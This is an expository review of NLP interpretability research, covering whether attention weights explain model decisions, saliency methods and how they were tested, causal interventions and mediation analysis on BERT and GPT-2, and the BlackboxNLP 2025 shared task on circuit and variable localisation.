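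| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show that they faithfully explain the recurrent network's own decisions. A doctor's list of words associated with diabetes might also help the simple model, but it wouldn't explain how the recurrent network works.

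The imitating model answers the objection that no real model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it to minimise

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

where the first term measures how far its predictions differ from the original's, the second how far its attention differs, and λ sets how much the second counts. On full film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original's 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, on a scale that ends at about 0.69.

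This result supports Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests, because one model trained on the whole dataset made nearly the same predictions with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged this and warned researchers against treating attention as the only correct explanation of a decision. Their reply undermined Jain and Wallace's experimental design more than the conclusion, by showing that the per-text replacements had exaggerated how freely attention can change.

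The conclusion may not extend to every task. Bastings and Filippova report that Vashishth and colleagues considered text classification the wrong task to test, because random attention weights hardly affect classification, whereas equal weights make a translation model much worse.

### What people find convincing

Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some definitions of explanation require only plausibility, so two different explanations are not a problem. But testing plausibility requires asking people, which Jain and Wallace hadn't done. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) reported people's judgments from about 700 comparisons of two systems. They judged the attention weights sensible 87.9% of the time for one system and 93.3% for the other, whose attention had additional training. Yet finding the most influential word with the second system's weights took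 about 17 attempts on average, worse than the random baseline.

An explanation that highlights the words a person would have picked can be worse than none for someone debugging a model, because it hides the cases in which the model relied on something else. According to Bastings and Filippova, Pruthi and colleagues deliberately trained models to put little attention on certain forbidden words while still relying on them. A company could use this to hide that its hiring software depends on an applicant's gender.

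### Saliency methods as the alternative

At the 2020 workshop, Bastings and Filippova asked who wants the explanation and why. In most of the papers they discussed, the aim was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a developer, who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods exist for exactly this purpose. They give each input word a score for its contribution to the output, and there are several kinds:

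- The plain gradient measures how much the output would respond to a small change in a word's embedding.
- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself.
- Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, because the gradient can be close to zero at the real input even when a word matters.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the words.
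- Occlusion blanks out a word and records how much the output changes.

The input with the largest gradient may not contribute most to the output. If a model computes 5a + b, and a is 0 and b is 2, the output is more sensitive to a, but all of its value comes from b. The plain gradients are 5 and 1, while gradient × input gives 0 and 2. Bastings and Filippova therefore distinguished sensitivity from saliency and counted only saliency as a measure of contribution.

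In "The elephant in the interpretability room", Bastings and Filippova (2020) mainly argued that most saliency methods take into account the whole computation from words to output, whereas attention weights come from one point in the middle, where the hidden states have already mixed information from several words. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. They also asked why anyone would judge attention by comparing it with gradients instead of using the gradients themselves.

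Bastings and Filippova (2020) didn't dismiss attention altogether. They considered studying what attention heads do a legitimate goal, and thought attention may be useful to some users. They cited a study in which people finished a task faster with attention that had been trained with supervision. They also listed weaknesses of saliency methods. Blanking out a word creates an input unlike anything in training, which may itself change the output. One score per word can't express how words work together.

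### Testing saliency methods on known answers

The argument for saliency methods depends on their explanations being correct, which is hard to check when nobody knows how the model works. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) therefore trained small recurrent networks on tasks with obvious correct explanations, adding or subtracting two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. In a subtraction, the first number should count positively, the second negatively, and everything else not at all.

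Gradient × input, occlusion and one version of relevance propagation were almost perfect on addition. On subtraction, occlusion did poorly, while the other two still worked well. Occlusion's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the first number but −0.69 with the second, where −1 would be correct, and only 25% of the total went to the two numbers in the subtraction. Arras and colleagues thought this was probably because the networks had never received a sequence with one of the numbers missing.

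The ranking of the methods changed when they removed up to three words from real film-review sentences and measured the loss in accuracy. On a scale where random removal is 0 and a form of occlusion is 100, relevance propagation scored 97, gradient × input 66 and the plain gradient 35. This test favours occlusion, which also works by removing words. Only relevance propagation did well in both experiments, though other versions of it failed badly in the arithmetic experiment.

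Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, went further and set the networks' weights by hand. In one task, the network had to detect whether a string contained certain pairs of letters in order, possibly with other letters in between, as "acb" contains "ab". Hao built two networks that classify every string correctly. One counts letters and pairs, while the other moves between a fixed set of states and stores only its current state and the latest letter.

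To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. A good method should need few deletions. The table gives the average percentage of the string deleted.

| Method | Counting network | State network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
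| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and were hardly better than chance on the other, although the two networks give identical answers. On the state network, three of the methods gave a score only to the last letter when explaining the network's own answer. In another network, which predicts closing brackets, every gradient was zero, so all the gradient methods gave only zero scores.

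Hao's networks are unusual in that many of their internal switches are fully on or off, which makes gradients vanish. These methods may work better on trained networks. It is also debatable whether two networks that work differently should get the same explanation. In the counting network, relevance propagation ignored the first letter of a pair because the second letter increases the counter. That is arguably faithful to the mechanism, but it doesn't tell a developer which letters the answer depended on.

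These experiments weaken Jain and Wallace's first premise. A low correlation between attention and gradients may mean that attention is wrong, that gradients are wrong, or both. The experiments don't show that attention is reliable, since neither of them tested it. Bastings and Filippova's advice still seems right for the goal they describe, as long as the developer first tests the chosen method on a similar network.

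### Reading attention in later models

The dispute was still going in 2022, when the BlackboxNLP programme included Hessam Amini and Leila Kosseim's *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?* The title suggests that faithfulness is a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better than a yes or no. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out that attention weights can't show whether a word counted for or against a prediction, because they are never negative. They found that words with high weights sometimes counted against it.

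Later work has moved towards theory. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides in 2019 had relied mainly on experiments, and offers a mathematical analysis. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that formal arguments against attention in transformers, such as BERT, are incorrect. They compute what they call efficient attention, which isolates the effective components of the weights, and report that it plays a causal role in predictions. This addresses the problem in the two-word example, where the weights could change without any effect. However, it defends these processed weights, not the raw ones that people usually display. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) returned to recurrent networks, using them for natural language inference.

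Today's large language models are also transformers, and their attention is harder to interpret than that of the networks in the 2019 dispute, which had one set of weights per text. Even the smaller BERT has 144 heads, and someone who wants to explain its answer must decide which to read and how to combine them. A map of one head's weights can still suggest what that head does, as it did for the heads that link objects to verbs and for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. But the map shouldn't be presented to a user as the reason for an answer unless someone has changed the head's output and found that the answer changes.

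## Early interventions on hidden states

An intervention changes a hidden state while a model is running, and the later layers then compute from the changed state. If the output changes too, something in that hidden state affected it. A probe can't show this, because it can detect information that the model never uses. The test is less conclusive when the output stays the same, since the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

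Two early interventions grew out of work on probes. In *Under the Hood* (2018), Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a recurrent language model represented a sentence's subject as singular or plural. The probes helped them find where this information became corrupted before the model chose a wrong verb form. They then used the probes to correct the model's hidden states in difficult sentences, and accuracy rose considerably. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues instead erased a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states and measured how this affected the model's word predictions. The results supported Ravichander and colleagues' objection to probes.

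### Testing BERT against an algorithm

These experiments tested whether a model uses a property, but not how. At the 2020 workshop, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) tested whether BERT follows a particular algorithm when it reasons about negation. Anyone who dances moves, so "dance" implies "move". Negation reverses the implication, so "not move" implies "not dance".

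The MoNLI dataset is built from the sentences of SNLI, an older NLI dataset. Each pair consists of a sentence and a copy with one noun replaced by a more general or more specific one, and the dataset includes both orders. "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers", but in the other order the label is neutral. Without "not", the two labels swap. MoNLI has 2,678 pairs, of which 1,202 contain "not", and the two labels are equally common.

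After fine-tuning on SNLI, BERT got 94.4% of the MoNLI pairs without "not" right and 2.2% of the pairs with it. It evidently answered as if "not" weren't there. Only 38 SNLI examples have negation in both sentences, which may have been the cause, but adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference. Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on some of the MoNLI pairs with "not" and tested it on others with different nouns. It got 90.0% of these right and still scored 90.5% on SNLI.

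This was the model they looked inside. A simple algorithm solves all of MoNLI:

1. Store whether the second sentence's noun is more general or more specific than the first's.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the stored relation.
3. Answer "follows" if the result is "more general" and "neutral" if it is "more specific".

If BERT works this way, some hidden state should contain the relation between the nouns, and the later layers should use it. Geiger and colleagues considered the hidden states at the two nouns and at the marker that starts the input, in each of the twelve layers, for a total of 36 places. They first trained linear probes, which detected the relation with high accuracy and selectivity at 34 places and the final answer at 32. These results are compatible with the algorithm, but also with many other ways of reaching the answer, and they hardly narrow down where BERT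 might store the relation.

They therefore used interchange interventions, which replace a hidden state with the one the model computes for a different input. Here is how one would work, with an invented pair about a pug as the different input:

1. Run BERT on "The pug is asleep" and "The dog is asleep", where the second noun is more general. Save the hidden state of "dog" at layer 3.
2. Run BERT on the sentences about the children, who are not holding plants in the first and not holding flowers in the second. The second noun is more specific, "not" reverses this, and BERT answers "follows".
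3. Run the pair about the children again, but replace the hidden state of "flowers" at layer 3 with the saved one for "dog". Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Compare BERT's new answer with the algorithm's. If the stored relation changes to "more general" and "not" stays in place, the algorithm's answer becomes "neutral".

If BERT's answer also becomes "neutral", this hidden state acts as the stored relation, at least for these two inputs. Inserting a state from a pair with the same relation should leave the answer unchanged, even if that pair has a different label. For example, the state from "The children are holding plants" and "The children are holding flowers" should not change the answer, although that pair's label is neutral. The method can therefore distinguish a hidden state that contains the relation from one that already contains the answer.

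For a set of examples S and a place L in the network, BERT matches the algorithm if, for every i and j in S,

Algorithm(i, with the relation from j) = BERT(i, with the hidden state at L from j)

Testing every pair of examples at all 36 places would have taken almost 300 million interventions. Geiger and colleagues ran a random sample at each place, then ran all of the roughly 7 million interventions at the most promising one, the second sentence's noun at layer 3. They then searched for sets of examples in which every swap had the right result. The four largest sets they report had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples and didn't overlap.

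Together these sets contain 245 examples, or 9% of MoNLI, and the match holds only for swaps within a set, which is why the title includes the word "partially". Geiger and colleagues pointed out that the true extent may be greater, because they tested only one place fully, BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, and their search method wasn't guaranteed to find the largest sets.

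If each intervention had produced a random answer, the expected number of matching sets with more than 20 examples would have been below one in a hundred million. This baseline is rather easy to beat, because similar words have similar hidden states, so swaps between them should have similar results even in a model that doesn't follow the algorithm. The largest set used only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that the set was semantically coherent, but it could also mean that BERT had learned something about a few groups of words rather than a general rule. The experiment gives good evidence that BERT used the relation between the nouns in some cases, but it doesn't show how BERT handled most of the others.

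### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen part of the model. This is a less ambitious goal, because it doesn't require an algorithm to compare the model with. The idea comes from statistics. For example, if a drug's side effect leads patients to take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness, the drug has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

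Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this to GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. In one example, they gave the model the beginning "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" as the next word by that of "she". The ratio was about 0.14, and it rose to 13.1 when they replaced "nurse" with "man".

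The part of the model under study, such as an attention head or a neuron (one of the numbers in a hidden state), is the mediator. Let y(a, b) be the ratio of "he" to "she" when the sentence contains the word a but the mediator has the value it would have with the word b. For one sentence, the effects are

Total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

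Indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Here the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Vig and colleagues measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the sentence and giving only that neuron the value it has for "man". They averaged these effects over many sentences.

The experiments on attention heads used longer sentences, such as one in which a nurse examines a farmer "because she". They compared how likely the model was to continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer, and changed "she" to "he". In the small version of GPT-2, changing the attention weights of 10 heads had as much effect as changing those of all 144. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. One of the strongest heads attended to the person who fit the stereotype, and another attended to the other person. These results show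 that particular attention weights affected the output, which attention maps displayed as explanations do not show.

In the sentences about professions, changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and most of that 4% were in the word embeddings and the first layer. But the remaining heads or neurons may still matter, because some could have opposite effects that cancel out.

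Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects of the top heads roughly added up to the total effect. Their formulas guarantee this only for linear models, and GPT-2 isn't one. At the 2022 workshop, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, used logarithms instead:

Total effect = log [y(new, new) / y(old, old)]

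Direct effect = log [y(new, old) / y(old, old)]

Indirect effect = log [y(new, new) / y(new, old)]

The direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect, because y(new, old) cancels when one adds them. The indirect effect now measures how much of the total effect is lost when the sentence changes but the mediator keeps its old value.

Ban and colleagues studied distributivity, or whether a statement about a group also holds for each member. If Mia and Lin laughed, then Mia laughed, but if Mia and Lin pushed a rock, they may have done it together, so it is less clear that Mia pushed a rock. The researchers tested six models related to BERT, all fine-tuned on MNLI, on 328 such sentence pairs. Five models answered "follows" every time and the sixth almost every time, so their answers did not reflect the difference.

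The results for probabilities were different. Here y is the probability of any answer other than "follows", divided by the probability of "follows". Replacing a verb phrase like "laughed" with one like "pushed a rock" raised y significantly in five of the six models. In the model with the largest effect, the natural logarithm of y rose by 0.856 on average, which corresponds to multiplying y by about 2.4. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the middle layers.

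Ban and colleagues concluded that these models have some understanding of distributivity. The shared-words shortcut can't explain the difference, because the second sentence repeats words from the first in both versions. But the swap changes more than distributivity, since "pushed a rock" is longer than "laughed" and has an object, and a model might respond to those differences. Mediation analysis can locate the effect of a change in the text, but it can't determine which aspect of the change caused it.

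### Learning which neurons to change

Earlier researchers had often set one neuron at a time to zero and checked the output. This misses neurons that matter only as a group, and nobody can test every group in a network with 1,300 neurons. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, which appeared in the 2022 proceedings, trained the intervention itself. They replaced a hidden state h with

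ĥ = (1 − m) ⊙ h + m ⊙ b

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The list m contains a 1 for every neuron to change and a 0 for every neuron to leave alone, and b contains the new values. They trained both to make the model prefer a different word, for example "admire" over "admires", with a limit on the number of changed neurons and a penalty for disturbing other predictions.

They tried this on a recurrent language model:

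| Task | When they intervened | Preference reversed | Neurons changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural verb | At the subject only | 88.8% | 5.0 |
| Singular or plural verb | At every word | 99.3% | 3.3 |
| "He" or "she" after a profession | At the subject only | 95.8% | 5.7 |
| "He" or "she" after a profession | At every word | 100% | 3.3 |

When intervening on verbs at every word, the method found two neurons that an earlier study had already linked to grammatical number. It also found others that the earlier study had missed, including two selected in all 25 runs. Results were similar for five newly trained copies of the network, where on average the method selected 4.7 neurons and reversed 88.7% of preferences.

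De Cao and colleagues concluded that these neurons have no other discernible role. This conclusion is stronger than the data support, because they checked for side effects only in sentences built from templates. The selected neurons also varied between runs. For "he" and "she", with a change at the subject only, three neurons were selected in all ten runs and seven others in one to six. More than one small group of neurons can therefore reverse the model's choice.

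### Editing facts and induction heads

Two of the invited speakers in 2022 presented related work on larger models. One of them, David Bau, spoke about editing a model's weights, according to the abstracts in the BlackboxNLP proceedings. Such an edit affects every later run, unlike an intervention on a hidden state, which affects only one. His examples included ROME, which traces which weights in a GPT model store a fact and then modifies them. He presented causal mediation analysis as a key to understanding huge models.

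Someone might use such a method to change a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The edit should also work when the question is worded differently, but it shouldn't change the answer about the Louvre's location. Bau discussed the trade-off between these two aims. Results from MEMIT, later work by the same group, suggested that direct editing might scale orders of magnitude better than ordinary fine-tuning.

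Catherine Olsson spoke about induction heads, which are attention heads that make a model more likely to predict token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. Olsson hypothesized that these heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. During training, induction heads develop just as in-context learning suddenly improves.

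Olsson presented strong causal evidence for small models made only of attention layers. For larger models, which also have other kinds of layers, the evidence was correlational, and in the abstract Olsson calls the overall case "preliminary and indirect". Correlational evidence is weaker because two things that appear at the same moment in training may both result from a third.

### Objections

An intervention can put a model into a state that no sentence would produce, and the model's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. De Cao and colleagues similarly noted that setting neurons to zero may not switch off their function. Their own method is also open to this problem, because many of the values it learned were 1.00 or −1.00, the limits of what neurons in this type of network can reach.

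Interchange interventions reduce this problem because each inserted hidden state comes from a real input. The combination can still be unnatural, as when a state for "dog" is inserted into a sentence about children and flowers. Geiger and colleagues' design offers some protection because the answer had to change for some swaps and stay the same for others. A model in a meaningless state would be unlikely to do both correctly across many swaps. The dispute continued in 2024, when Makelov and colleagues warned that methods that replace only part of a hidden state can create an "interpretability illusion". Wu and colleagues published a reply.

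Hase and colleagues objected in 2023 that locating a fact may not show where to edit it. An intervention can show that a hidden state carried a fact during a run, but someone editing the model needs to know which change to the weights will alter the answer, and a change in a later layer might override what an earlier one contributed. This objection weakens the case for using interventions to choose where to edit, but it doesn't refute what they show about the original run. An edit can also be useful even if the reason for choosing its location was wrong.

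The most fundamental objection concerns newer methods that search for an algorithm's variables inside a hidden state. Geiger and other colleagues later developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the hidden state and swaps only some of the rotated numbers. This lets it find a variable that is spread over many neurons. But a rotation is linear, and a model might store a variable nonlinearly, so researchers may want to allow more flexible mappings.

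Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states, which Pimentel and colleagues also relied on in their argument about mutual information. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from the hidden state, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and construct a hidden state that makes the network give that answer. Because the mapping itself computes the algorithm's answer, the match reveals nothing about the network.

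Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". They compared language models with an algorithm that stores the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, models with random weights gave the algorithm's answer after 100% of swaps. With a linear mapping, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model learned the task.

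Probing researchers had faced the same problem with large probes and never fully settled it. Restricting the mapping to linear functions helps if the model stores the variable linearly, but researchers have to assume that it does. Testing on new material also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed. The theorem hardly affects Geiger and colleagues' 2020 experiment, because they swapped whole hidden states and had no mapping to train. Their flexibility was instead in choosing, after the fact, the examples on which BERT matched the algorithm.

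### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP later organised a direct comparison of such methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparison, which had two tracks and used an existing benchmark with four language models, from GPT-2 to the much larger Llama 3.1.

In one track, teams looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that produce a behaviour. The organisers replaced everything outside a circuit with values from a different input and computed

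f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, and "nothing" means that no component keeps its original value. A score of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the whole model's. They repeated this for nine circuit sizes and used two measures. One rewards high values of f, and the other penalises any distance from 1.

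Three teams entered eight methods. Combining the scores of several existing methods did best on the first measure. On the names task in GPT-2, it scored 2.43, against 2.30 for the best existing method. Removing connections whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative did well on the second measure, a distance where 0 is perfect. On the names task it scored between 0.01 and 0.04 across the four models, but a strong existing method was already in that range. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 it scored 0.45, against 0.09 for a simple existing method. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best and that the best choice seemed to depend on the measure.

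In the other track, teams had to find variables such as the continent of a city. Swapping the continent stored for Paris with the one stored for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Asia. One team entered two extensions of DAS. The table gives the percentage of swaps in Llama 3.1 that had the intended result, averaged over layers. A dash means there was no entry.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Carried digit in addition |
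|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole hidden state | 53 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | 84 | 70 | 72 | – | 53 |
| DAS with a small network | 83 | 70 | 72 | 81 | – |

Swapping whole hidden states, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2020, did worst on every variable, probably because it also replaces information that should stay. The new methods improved on DAS for facts about cities, but not for addition. Arad and colleagues cited Sutter and colleagues' result and asked for more checks that the variables are in the model, since a flexible method might learn them itself. The small network, though more flexible than the simple step, did no better on cities.
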